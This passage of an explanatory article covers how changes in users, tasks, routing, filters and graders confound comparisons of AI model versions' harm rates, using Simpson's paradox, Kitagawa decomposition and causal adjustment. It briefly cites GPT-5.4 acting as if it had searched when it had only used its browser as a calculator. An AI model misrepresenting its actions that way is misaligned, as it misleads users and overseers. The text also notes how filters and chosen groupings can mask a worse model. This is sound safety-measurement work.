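# Comparing the safety of AI model versions when their users, tasks and reviewers change

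## What can change between two model versions besides the model?

Developers of large language models replace them every few months, and each replacement raises the question of whether the new model produces harmful outputs more or less often in real use than the old one did. The counts used to answer it come from live traffic, where nobody assigns users to versions at random. A difference between two versions may therefore come from the model, its users, their requests, the safeguards around it, or the method of counting harms. Health researchers faced the same problem when they began to compare death rates between hospitals, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

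*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that responses falling short of the company's own standard became 65% to 80% less frequent across a range of mental health topics after an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had trained the model, with help from clinicians, to recognise distress better. It had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. For suicide and self-harm, it reported a 65% reduction that followed both "additional safeguards and the improved model". The model may well account for most of the reduction, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much.

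A *model version* is one trained model in a series, such as GPT-5.1 followed by GPT-5.2. Users interact with a *deployed system*, which includes the model, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its filters, its tools, and any routing that sends requests to different models. Product names don't always distinguish between the two. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes GPT-5 as a unified system in which a router chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, so one name covers several models. By contrast, in June 2026 Anthropic released a single underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards.

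The *deployment population* consists of the users, requests, tasks and permissions that a version meets in real use. Its *case mix*, a term from hospital statistics, is the shares of easy and risky cases in it. A *grader*, either a person or another model, decides whether an output counts as harmful. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful outputs per 100,000 conversations or assistant turns. For example, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 for one misbehaviour of GPT-5.4, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

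The unit used to count a problem can change between versions. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of users active in a given week but in 0.01% of messages. The first rate is seven times the second, so a rate per user before a release cannot be compared directly with a rate per message after it.

### The observed rate as a sum

Sort all the cases that a version handles into *strata*, groups of similar cases such as coding help, medical questions or conversations with a user in distress. The rate that a developer observes for version $v$ is then

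$$R_v=\sum_s p_v(s)\,\bigl[\,h_v(s)\,c_v(s)+(1-h_v(s))\,f_v(s)\,\bigr]$$

Here $p_v(s)$ is the share of the version's cases that fall in stratum $s$, and $h_v(s)$ is the true probability of a harmful output in that stratum. The grader catches a share $c_v(s)$ of harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share $f_v(s)$ of harmless ones. A perfect grader would have $c=1$ and $f=0$, which would reduce the formula to the sum of $p_v(s)h_v(s)$ over the strata. Multiplying $R_v$ by 100,000 gives the rate in the usual units.

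A small change in what users write about can greatly change the rate of harmful answers, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Suppose a model answers 10% of those messages harmfully, and 2 in 100,000 of all other messages (both rates are invented). Those messages then contribute 5 harms per 100,000 messages overall and the rest contribute 2, for a true rate of 7. If their share doubles to 0.1%, the same model's true rate rises to 12, an increase of about 70%.

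When harms are this rare, a change in the grader can shift the observed rate by a similar amount. If the grader catches 90% of harms and wrongly flags 5 harmless outputs in every 100,000, the original true rate of 7 per 100,000 becomes an observed rate of 11.3. If new grading instructions cut the false alarms to 2 per 100,000, the observed rate would fall to 8.3, a drop of more than a quarter with the same model and users.

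| Change between two releases | Term that moves |
|---|---|
| The developer trains a new model | $h_v(s)$ |
| The developer rewrites the system prompt, adds a filter or connects a tool | $h_v(s)$, although the model is the same |
| New users arrive, or existing users bring other tasks or grant wider permissions | $p_v(s)$ |
| A router, an access rule or a price sends some cases to another version | $p_v(s)$, for both versions at once |
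| The grader gets new instructions, or another grader takes over | $c_v(s)$ and $f_v(s)$ |

The table holds only if the strata are fine enough. Suppose a developer puts all coding sessions into one stratum, and users begin to let the agent run commands without asking first. Riskier sessions then replace safer ones within the stratum, and $h_v(s)$ changes as if the model had become worse.

### Users, tasks and permissions move on their own

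In practice the shares do change, both at releases and between them. The most detailed figures for AI agents are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it stopped, whether because it had finished, had a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

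That growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic reasons that if capability alone drove autonomy, autonomy should have jumped sharply with each launch. It suggests other causes: experienced users trust the tool more, tasks are more ambitious, and the product has steadily improved.

The argument counts against the idea that turns lengthen as soon as a new model arrives, but it is weaker against the idea that they lengthen gradually afterwards. Users may not all switch on launch day, and those who do may need weeks to find out what the new model can manage, so a real jump in capability could appear as a slope. The published curve is also a seven-day rolling average, which smooths any sudden change. Opposing effects may also cancel out. Anthropic points out that a more capable model can finish the same work faster, which shortens turns, while harder tasks lengthen them. The smooth curve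 makes it likely that people's use of the agent kept changing while the model stayed fixed. However, it can't show how much of the growth came from the model, the users or the product, and Anthropic says it measures only the net result. A long turn is not itself a harm, though it gives an agent more opportunity to do something wrong before anyone looks.

More experienced users also gave Claude Code more freedom to act. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions, so they seem to have replaced advance approval with watching and stepping in. These numbers don't show whether that raises or lowers the harm rate, but they do mean that the same bad command from the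 same model can require a person's approval in one session and run immediately in another.

Some of the difference may come from which users stay. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published in mid-February had averaged about five a day. These people may have been readier to hand over control from the start. Whether they were hardly matters for comparing versions, because a population with more of them has a different case mix either way.

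The users can also change. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so around half of its users by then were new or nearly new. Over the same weeks, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic guesses that a larger and more varied group of users changed the distribution of turn lengths, and that people returning from the holidays switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks. If a new version had come out in mid-January, it would have been easy to attribute the shorter turns to the model.

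The kind of work also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by their main purpose. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, including deployment and configuration, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. Because a deployment mistake can disrupt a live service and a failed bug fix often only wastes time, an agent whose behavior hadn't changed could plausibly cause more serious harm in April than in October.

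Ordinary chat prompts drift in the same way. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures this drift with a framework called LENS. The data came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access. Seegmiller and Preum kept only the opening prompts in English and grouped them by date (twelve successive periods), type of user (how early someone arrived and how much they wrote), and region. They then compared samples of 1,000 prompts using MAUVE, a similarity score on which 1 means a close match and 0 means almost no overlap.

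Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other, but samples from different periods averaged 0.54, samples from different user groups 0.61, and samples from different regions 0.05. As an example of the change over time, an early user asked for sentences with the word "impartial", while a later one supplied a structured brief for writing image-generation prompts. The regional score may exaggerate the difference between regions, because one of the representative Paris prompts is in French, so the English filter evidently let through some text in other languages.

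Seegmiller and Preum also tested whether such shifts hurt performance. They fine-tuned three small open models on each of 27 sets of prompts and answers, producing 81 models, and tested them in 192 combinations of training data and later use. Each test compared a model trained on earlier prompts, or on another group's prompts, with an "oracle" model whose training data matched the test. GPT-4o judged the mismatched model's answer to be the worse one in 73% of comparisons on average.

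The 73% is a loss rate in head-to-head contests, not a drop in quality, and it averages results that differ widely. Across time, the mismatched model lost 44% of contests and won 37%, which is a fairly mild handicap. Across user groups and regions, it lost about 88% and won 1% or 2%. Part of this contrast may come from the design, because in the time tests both models could draw on the same early months of data. The models were also far smaller than current commercial ones. LENS is good evidence that the shares $p_v(s)$ change over a year, but it does not measure harm, since the judge rated the quality of answers and not their safety.

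Williams and colleagues list further sources of drift in large commercial services: new applications, world events, third-party tools, privacy changes and the seasons. They found that misbehaviour rates often vary more within one deployment than between neighbouring ones, although system-prompt updates make that comparison less clear.

### How cases reach one version and not another

Developers also deliberately sort cases between versions, so two versions have different populations even in the same week.

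The most direct change is in routing, which determines which model answers a message. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch happens message by message and is temporary. One conversation can therefore contain replies from two models, so if harms are counted per conversation, it may not be clear which model to attribute them to.

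Suppose the fast model fails in 8% of distress cases and the reasoning model in 4%. If the router starts sending all of those cases to the reasoning model, the number of harms in them halves. The fast model's overall harm rate falls because it no longer handles its hardest cases, and the reasoning model's overall rate rises because it now handles them. Someone who looked only at each model's overall rate would conclude that the fast model had become safer and the reasoning model more dangerous, even though neither model had changed.

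With Anthropic's Fable models, risky requests go in the opposite direction, from a stronger model to a weaker one. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, separate classifiers checked requests to Fable 5 and sent those that touched on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor) to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. More than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback, but the rest are not a random sample. They contain many of the requests most likely to end in serious harm, along with some innocent ones, because Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious.

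The rules have since changed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Requests about biology, and some about developing frontier language models, now fall back to Opus 5, while offensive cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model. Anthropic also updated the biology classifier on 6 August 2026. Such a change can alter the case mix of both the sending and receiving models without a new release.

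The same help page describes two fallback rules that would mislead an analyst who overlooked them. In the Claude apps, a conversation that has fallen back stays on Opus unless the user switches it back, so Opus also handles the later turns, which may be harmless. On the API, which developers use to build their own products, fallback happens only if the customer sets it up. The same request can therefore get an Opus answer in the app and only a refusal through the API. If the share of API traffic grows between two versions, their records will differ for that reason alone.

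Restricted access limits who can use a model, whereas routing determines which model handles each request. At launch, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers it had chosen, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Mythos 5 presumably receives many more requests for exploit code than Fable 5 does. A raw count of outputs containing exploit code would therefore make it look much more dangerous than its twin, even though its outputs might well have led to fewer attacks.

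Price has a similar effect, though a less deliberate one. According to OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT's voice feature, subscribers on the cheaper Go plan get a mini model, while Plus subscribers get the full one. Usage limits also split a single user's traffic between models. The GPT-5 system card describes an arrangement in which a mini version of each model handles requests after a user reaches the limit. The mini models therefore receive more of the requests made late in periods of heavy use, so comparing them with the full models means comparing different people at different points in their day.

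Referral hospitals have a similar problem because they take in patients whom other hospitals cannot treat, which raises their death rates. Relias Media's *The Downside of Accepting Critically Ill Patients in Transfer* summarises a 2003 study by Rosenberg and colleagues at the University of Michigan. Patients transferred to their intensive care unit from other hospitals were sicker and did worse than those admitted directly, and benchmarking that ignored where patients had come from wrongly indicated an excessive death rate. The reasoning model behind OpenAI's router is in a similar position because the router sends it the harder requests.

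Transferred cases are not always the worst ones, though. *Demographics and outcomes of critically ill patients transferred from other hospitals* (Rishu, Aldawood and colleagues, 2013) covers 7,654 intensive care patients in Riyadh, of whom 611 had come from other hospitals. Of the transferred patients, 35% died in hospital, compared with 33.1% of those who came through the emergency department and 51.2% of those from the hospital's own wards. The three groups hardly differed when their deaths were compared with the number a severity score predicted. The likely reason transferred patients did not fare worse is that some of the sickest never arrived, because the hospital accepted only patients stable enough to travel and a shortage of beds meant a long wait.

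The Michigan team, by contrast, still found higher mortality among transferred patients after adjusting in detail for illness, as Rishu and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. This suggests that being transferred was a sign of risk that the measurements had missed. A router's decision may also reflect risk that an analyst hasn't measured. Two messages can look alike to an analyst who sees only their topic, even though the router responded to something earlier in the conversation. AI developers have an advantage over hospitals here because they write the routing rules and can log every decision, so they can compare versions on cases that the router treated alike.

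### When the filter earns the score

Even with identical cases, a safety result may be a property of the whole system rather than of the model inside it. Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) is an unusually clean example. The benchmark covers 335 risk categories drawn from government and company AI policies, and it gave each of 14 models 2,680 harmful prompts in four languages. A judge model gave 1 point for a refusal, half a point for a partial or evasive answer and nothing for full compliance.

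GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received perfect overall scores of 1.00 only because moderation on the companies' APIs blocked every attack prompt before the model processed it. These two scores therefore measure the filters, and how the models would have answered is unknown. The other twelve models' scores, which do measure their responses to harmful requests, ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

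The filter's score is the relevant one for someone worried about what the public can get out of the product, at least for prompts like these. But the filter may also block harmless requests. *AIR-BENCH Live* did not measure how often that happens, and a system that refused everything would also earn 1.00 under the benchmark's scoring.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show the difference between model and system even more clearly, because they share the same underlying model. Anthropic reported that classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the tasks in its cybersecurity evaluations, while it described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. For cyber requests, $h_v(s)$ therefore differs greatly between the two systems. Conversely, a developer could put a new, less cautious model behind a filter that stops every test prompt and get the same perfect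 benchmark score as before.

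## How can every group of users be safer while the overall rate gets worse?

With a perfect grader, a version's overall harm rate is the average of its stratum rates, weighted by its case mix. A new version can lower every one of those rates and still have a higher average if more of its cases come from the risky strata. This is an instance of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a difference that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the pooled data. Udny Yule discussed it in 1903, Edward Simpson described it in 1951, and Colin Blyth named it after Simpson in 1972. The standard examples come from outside AI and use real counts.

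### Kidney stones

*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared ways of removing kidney stones in 1,052 patients. Treatment counted as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Overall, open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%). Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation, succeeded in 289 of 350 (83%) and cost the health service about half as much.

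*Confounding*, a post on the website of the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou, gives the same results by size of stone:

| Stones | Open surgery | Keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 93% (81/87) | 87% (234/270) |
| Large | 73% (192/263) | 69% (55/80) |
| All | 78% (273/350) | 83% (289/350) |

Open surgery did better on both small and large stones. It looked worse overall because doctors tended to use it for the hard cases. Large stones made up 75% of the open-surgery cases, compared with 23% of the keyhole cases. The totals therefore mostly compare open surgery on large stones with keyhole surgery on small ones. Stone size is a *confounder*, something that affects both which treatment a patient gets and how likely the treatment is to work.

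### Admissions at Berkeley

In autumn 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of the women. When Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell looked for the departments responsible, in a 1975 article in *Science*, they found no general pattern of bias against women. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications:

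| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Freedman and colleagues recalculated the overall admission rates as if men and women had spread their applications across departments in the same way, a simple form of standardisation. The adjusted rates were 39% for men and 43% for women.

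Men still did slightly better in departments C and E, so the reversal is incomplete. According to the documentation of *UCB applicants*, a data set derived from the same counts as the table, those counts don't appear explicitly in the 1975 article and their origin is unclear. The wider finding doesn't depend on them, since the article used data from the whole university. Of the 85 departments it examined, 4 showed a significant bias against women and 6 against men.

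### Covid-19 in Italy and China

The Covid-19 figures are closer to the problem of comparing model versions, because they cover many groups and a rare outcome. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares the share of confirmed cases in Italy that had ended in death as of 9 March 2020 with the share in an earlier study from China.

| Age | Share of Italy's cases | Deaths/cases in Italy | Share of China's cases | Deaths/cases in China |
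|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0.5% | 0% (0/43) | 0.9% | 0% (0/416) |
| 10–19 | 1.1% | 0% (0/85) | 1.2% | 0.2% (1/549) |
| 20–29 | 3.7% | 0% (0/296) | 8.1% | 0.2% (7/3,619) |
| 30–39 | 5.9% | 0% (0/470) | 17.0% | 0.2% (18/7,600) |
| 40–49 | 11.1% | 0.1% (1/891) | 19.2% | 0.4% (38/8,571) |
| 50–59 | 18.1% | 0.2% (3/1,453) | 22.4% | 1.3% (130/10,008) |
| 60–69 | 18.3% | 2.5% (37/1,471) | 19.2% | 3.6% (309/8,583) |
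| 70–79 | 22.2% | 6.4% (114/1,785) | 8.8% | 8.0% (312/3,918) |
| 80 and over | 19.1% | 13.2% (202/1,532) | 3.2% | 14.8% (208/1,408) |
| All | 100% | 4.4% (357/8,026) | 100% | 2.3% (1,023/44,672) |

Italy had the lower fatality rate in every age group in which anyone died, yet its overall rate was almost twice China's. People aged 70 or over made up 41% of Italy's confirmed cases and 12% of China's.

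The gap between the countries then widened from 2.2 percentage points to 11.4 by late May. Von Kügelgen and colleagues estimated that Italy's older patients alone would have raised China's rate by 3 to 3.5 points, and this estimate changed little over the eleven weeks. The effect of Italy's age-specific rates was negative at first and became positive in mid-March, around when reports described the health system in the north as close to collapse. So the patients' ages explain the original reversal but not the later deterioration. A developer that tracked both effects each month could similarly tell whether a rising harm rate came from new kinds of requests or from worse answers to the old kinds.

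These rates cover only people who tested positive, and countries chose whom to test in different ways. So even a rate within one age group may partly reflect who got a test.

### When a reversal can occur

A weighted average lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers that go into it. Wijayatunga (2018), in *Viewing Simpson's Paradox*, uses this to show when a reversal is impossible. For harm rates, this means that if the new version's rate in its worst group is no higher than the old version's rate in its best group, no change in users can make the new version look worse overall. At Berkeley, if every department's admission rate for women had been higher than any department's rate for men, women would have had the higher overall rate wherever they applied.

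The mixes must also differ. If both versions meet the same shares $p(s)$, the overall change is the sum of $p(s)\,[h_2(s)-h_1(s)]$, which has to be negative when every group improves. (The two versions' cases must also be sorted by the same rule, since a group can appear to improve merely because someone relabelled its worst cases.) With just two groups, one safe and one risky, it is easy to work out how large the shift must be. Let $R_1$ be the old version's overall rate, and let $a_2$ and $b_2$ be the new version's rates in the safe and the risky group. The overall rate gets worse once the risky group's share $q_2$ of the new version's cases passes a threshold:

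$$q_2>\frac{R_1-a_2}{b_2-a_2}$$

If $b_2$ is no higher than $R_1$, the threshold is at least 100% and no reversal is possible.

Harm rates for language models probably differ more than enough between groups of users for the overall rate to rise while every group becomes safer. OpenAI reported improvements of 65% to 80% on mental health topics, which amount to a factor of three to five, but a conversation with a suicidal user may be hundreds of times as risky as a question about a spreadsheet.

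In a table of two treatments, two groups and two outcomes whose proportions are uniformly random, the probability of a reversal is exactly 1 in 60. However, real mixes aren't random, and a partial conflict between mix and rates is common. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared twelve populations (eleven countries and a cruise ship) in all 132 ordered pairs. In 64 of them, the ages of the patients pushed the overall rate one way and the age-specific rates pushed it the other. The overall comparison would have pointed the wrong way only where the age effect was larger.

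### Two versions of a model

Suppose a model has only two kinds of conversation, coding and personal advice. The figures here are invented, with harms counted per 100,000 conversations.

| | Version 1: share | Version 1: harm rate | Version 2: share | Version 2: harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 10 | 50% | 8 |
| Personal advice | 20% | 200 | 50% | 150 |
| Overall | 100% | 48 | 100% | 79 |

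Version 2's harm rate is 20% lower for coding and 25% lower for advice, but 65% higher overall. On a dashboard that showed only the last row, this would look like a serious regression. A much smaller shift in use would also have raised the overall rate. By the formula above, the overall rate gets worse once advice grows from 20% of conversations to more than (48 − 8)/(150 − 8), or about 28%.

The developer would want to know how much of the increase of 31 came from the change in use and how much from the change in answers. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide it in 1955. Each stratum contributes its share times its rate, so between the two versions its contribution changes by $p_2h_2-p_1h_1$. That difference can always be rewritten as

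$$p_2h_2-p_1h_1=(p_2-p_1)\,\frac{h_1+h_2}{2}+(h_2-h_1)\,\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the cross terms $p_1h_2$ and $p_2h_1$ cancel. Adding up over all the strata gives

$$R_2-R_1=\underbrace{\sum_s\,[p_2(s)-p_1(s)]\,\frac{h_1(s)+h_2(s)}{2}}_{\text{mix}}+\underbrace{\sum_s\,[h_2(s)-h_1(s)]\,\frac{p_1(s)+p_2(s)}{2}}_{\text{within-group rates}}$$

The mix term values each change in share at the average of the two versions' harm rates. The other term weights each change in harm rate by the average of the two shares. For the two versions above, the result is:

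| | Mix | Within-group rates | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −0.30 × 9 = −2.7 | −2 × 0.65 = −1.3 | −4.0 |
| Personal advice | +0.30 × 175 = +52.5 | −50 × 0.35 = −17.5 | +35.0 |
| Overall | +49.8 | −18.8 | +31.0 |

The change in use added 49.8 harms per 100,000 conversations, and the better answers removed 18.8. Shares have to add up to 100%, so the rise in advice and the fall in coding are the same change, and only the total in the mix column means much.

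The decomposition is arithmetic, so it holds whatever caused the shares to change. If people brought more personal problems to version 2 because it was warmer, someone might reasonably count part of the 49.8 against the model. Whether to use the grouped or the pooled figure depends on such causes, so the table alone isn't enough to decide.

### Why other weightings give other answers

Kitagawa's averages are a convention, and an analyst could reasonably choose other weights. Weighting the improvements by version 1's mix shows how much the new model would have helped the old users, while using version 2's mix shows the same for the new users. The mix term likewise depends on whether the analyst applies the old or new harm rate to the extra advice conversations.

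| Weights | Mix | Within-group rates | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rates for the mix, old mix for the rates | +57.0 | −11.6 | −14.4 |
| New rates for the mix, old mix for the rates | +42.6 | −11.6 | 0 |
| Old rates for the mix, new mix for the rates | +57.0 | −26.0 | 0 |
| Kitagawa's averages | +49.8 | −18.8 | 0 |

All four rows add up to +31. The remainder in the top row is an interaction. The model improved most in advice, and advice also became a larger share of conversations. This part of the change requires both the new model and the new mix, so it can't be attributed to either alone. Kitagawa's method divides it equally between them, but that division doesn't show how much each one caused.

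The same thing happens in the Covid-19 data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues started from China and changed one factor at a time. Switching to Italy's age-specific rates lowered the overall rate by 0.8 points, and switching to its age distribution raised it by 3.3. Those changes add up to an increase of 2.5 points, but the actual difference was 2.2. Kitagawa's formula applied to the same counts gives −0.9 and +3.1, which add up to 2.2.

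In these examples, the choice of weights changes only the size of the model's contribution, but it can also change the direction if a version gets better in one group and worse in another. Suppose version 2 had cut the advice rate to 150 as before but raised the coding rate from 10 to 30. The within-group change would be +6 (a deterioration) when weighted by the old mix and −15 (an improvement) when weighted by the new mix. Both figures are correct, because version 2 would have done more harm than version 1 among the old mix of users and less among the new mix.

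Anyone who publishes a decomposition should therefore state its weights, since the method's name may not be enough to identify them. Economists often explain pay gaps with a related technique, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, and some recent papers combine its name with Kitagawa's. Oaxaca and Sierminska object in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (2025) that the two methods share an aim but coincide only in special circumstances.

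### When easy requests hide a worse model

The same arithmetic can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose version 1 has the same rates as before, 48 overall, and the developer then connects the product to a popular code editor. Coding rises from 80% to 95% of conversations. If the model doesn't change, the overall rate still falls to 19.5, a 59% drop caused entirely by the larger share of coding conversations.

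Now suppose the developer also releases a version 2 that causes harm 20% more often in both kinds of conversation, with 12 harms per 100,000 coding conversations and 240 per 100,000 advice conversations. The overall rate still falls by about half, to 23.4. Kitagawa's formula attributes −31.35 of the change to the mix of conversations and +6.75 to the model, so the model's deterioration would be visible in the formula's result but not in the overall rate.

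The number of harmful conversations may move in the opposite direction from the rate. If version 1 handled 10 million conversations a month, 4,800 of them were harmful. If advice conversations then stay at 2 million while coding conversations grow from 8 million to 38 million, version 2 produces 9,360 harmful conversations. The number nearly doubles even though the rate halves. Most of the increase comes from the additional coding, but 800 of the extra harmful conversations are about advice, where the volume didn't change and the model got worse.

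South Africa's early Covid-19 figures show a similar pattern. In the data von Kügelgen and colleagues collected, 2.1% of people with confirmed cases there had died by late May 2020, slightly less than China's 2.3%. But South Africa's rate was higher in every age group from 30 upwards, and for people in their sixties it was 9.2%, compared with 3.6% in China. Only about 10% of South Africa's cases were in people aged 60 or over, compared with 31% of China's. South Africa's lower overall rate reflects its younger patients, though the same caution about differences in testing applies.

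### A finer grouping can reverse the answer again

Splitting the cases into coding and advice made version 2 of the original example look safer than version 1, but a further split can make it look more dangerous again. Suppose the developer separates coding sessions in which the user approves each command from those in which the agent acts without approval, and advice conversations that show signs of distress from those that don't.

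| | Version 1: share | Version 1: harm rate | Version 2: share | Version 2: harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, user approves commands | 60% | 4 | 45% | 5 |
| Coding, agent acts unasked | 20% | 28 | 5% | 35 |
| Advice, no sign of distress | 16% | 40 | 45% | 50 |
| Advice, signs of distress | 4% | 840 | 5% | 1,050 |
| Overall | 100% | 48 | 100% | 79 |

These figures are consistent with the earlier table, with coding as a whole still going from 10 to 8 and advice from 200 to 150. But version 2 is 25% worse in all four groups. It looked better in the earlier table because its new users mostly approved commands by hand and asked milder personal questions. Under Kitagawa's formula, the mix now contributes +17.1 and the within-group rates +13.9, compared with +49.8 and −18.8 under the coarser grouping.

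Four groups may not be enough. In his post, Bottou raises the same doubt about the kidney stone example. The availability of an experienced surgeon could have affected both the choice of operation and its success, and without a record of it, nobody can tell whether accounting for it would reverse the result again.

The statistician William Kruskal made a similar objection to the Berkeley study. He showed by example that the department-by-department conclusion could be wrong if a hidden factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, influenced both the choice of department and the admission decision. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) built a test that allows for any hidden factor of this kind, using inequalities that the data must satisfy if an applicant's sex had no direct effect on admission. They found overwhelming evidence that the six-department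 figures satisfy these inequalities. But the same figures are also compatible with discrimination, so they concluded that fairness is "undecidable" from these data.

They also give a formula for how large the direct effect could be. For department A, the effect could be anywhere from more than 80 percentage points against women to about 80 points in their favour. The range is wide because nobody knows how the people who applied elsewhere would have fared in department A.

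An analyst can also search for a grouping that produces a reversal. Wijayatunga shows that, except in extreme cases, one can mathematically define a grouping that reverses an overall association, though the groups may not correspond to anything real, and only someone who knows the subject can judge whether they do. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How To Win Without Overtly Cheating)* (2008) describes how a litigant might exploit this by finding the split that reverses the conclusion most strongly, then inventing a description for the groups. The paper also suggests using such a search honestly, to discover groups that matter. A developer that has labelled its conversations in hundreds of ways has hundreds of splits to choose from, so its breakdown is more convincing if it fixed the groups before it saw the harm counts.

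## When should a change in users be adjusted away, and when is it part of the model's effect?

In the coding-and-advice example, version 2 was safer for both kinds of conversation, yet its overall harm rate was higher. To judge the release, the developer has to know why advice conversations became more common, and counts of conversations and harms don't contain that information. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, makes the same point with a table of 80 imaginary patients, half of whom took a drug. The figures are recovery rates:

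| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% (18/30) | 70% (7/10) |
| Women | 20% (2/10) | 30% (9/30) |
| All | 50% (20/40) | 40% (16/40) |

Men recovered more often than women whether or not they took the drug, and they were also more likely to take it. That makes the drug look good in the bottom row. A doctor should go by the separate rows for men and women and not prescribe the drug.

Pearl then keeps the same counts but replaces gender with blood pressure, which the drug affects. The top row now contains patients whose blood pressure was low after treatment, and the middle row those whose blood pressure was high. Of the 40 patients who took the drug, 30 ended up with low blood pressure, compared with 10 of the 40 who didn't. The drug helps by lowering blood pressure, so comparing only patients with equal blood pressure leaves out that benefit. The doctor should now go by the bottom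 row and prescribe the drug, provided the patients who took it and those who didn't were alike to begin with.

The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed in 1981 that the same data can require opposite decisions. Pearl adds a rule for choosing between them, the *back-door criterion*. The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Any path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment is spurious, because it creates an association that the treatment didn't cause. A variable is safe to adjust for if it blocks every spurious path and is not an effect of the treatment. Gender meets both conditions, while blood pressure fails the second. The analyst has to draw the diagram from knowledge of the subject, since different diagrams can generate the same table.

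### A holiday season and a more permissive model

Suppose a developer replaces version 1 with version 2 in mid-December. Over the holidays, people write more about loneliness and family quarrels and less about spreadsheets. The season is a confounder, like stone size in the kidney stone study. The extra personal conversations would have happened under version 1 too, so the developer should adjust for them when judging version 2.

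Now suppose version 2 refuses fewer requests. People who had given up on version 1 hear about this and come back with questions about drug doses or other people's passwords. The type of request is then a *mediator*, meaning that the new version changes it and it in turn changes the harm rate. If the developer adjusts for it, the result leaves out the harm that the release caused by attracting those requests.

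Pearl also cites a causal version of the rule that a reversal can occur only when case mixes differ. A release that makes every group safer can raise the overall rate only by changing the groups' relative sizes.

Pearl shows that adjusting for something developers recorded before the release can bias the comparison, even though the release can't have changed it. Suppose technology enthusiasts tend to switch to version 2 early and to read help pages. People in distress also tend to read help pages, and they are more likely to have a harmful conversation. Even if enthusiasm and distress are unrelated among users overall, help-page readers who aren't enthusiasts are more likely to be in distress than those who are. Adjusting for help-page visits would therefore make version 2 look safer than it is.

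### Three questions about one release

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict, and provides a notation for models that change their own case mix. In one of its examples, a bank judges an applicant likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper writes $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results from deploying model $\theta$. Its *decoupled performative risk* is the average loss of one model on the cases that result from deploying another.

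If a harmful output counts as a loss of 1 and any other output as 0, this risk is a harm rate. For version $j$ answering the cases that arrive when version $i$ is in use, it is

$$R(i,j)=\sum_s p_i(s)\,h_j(s)$$

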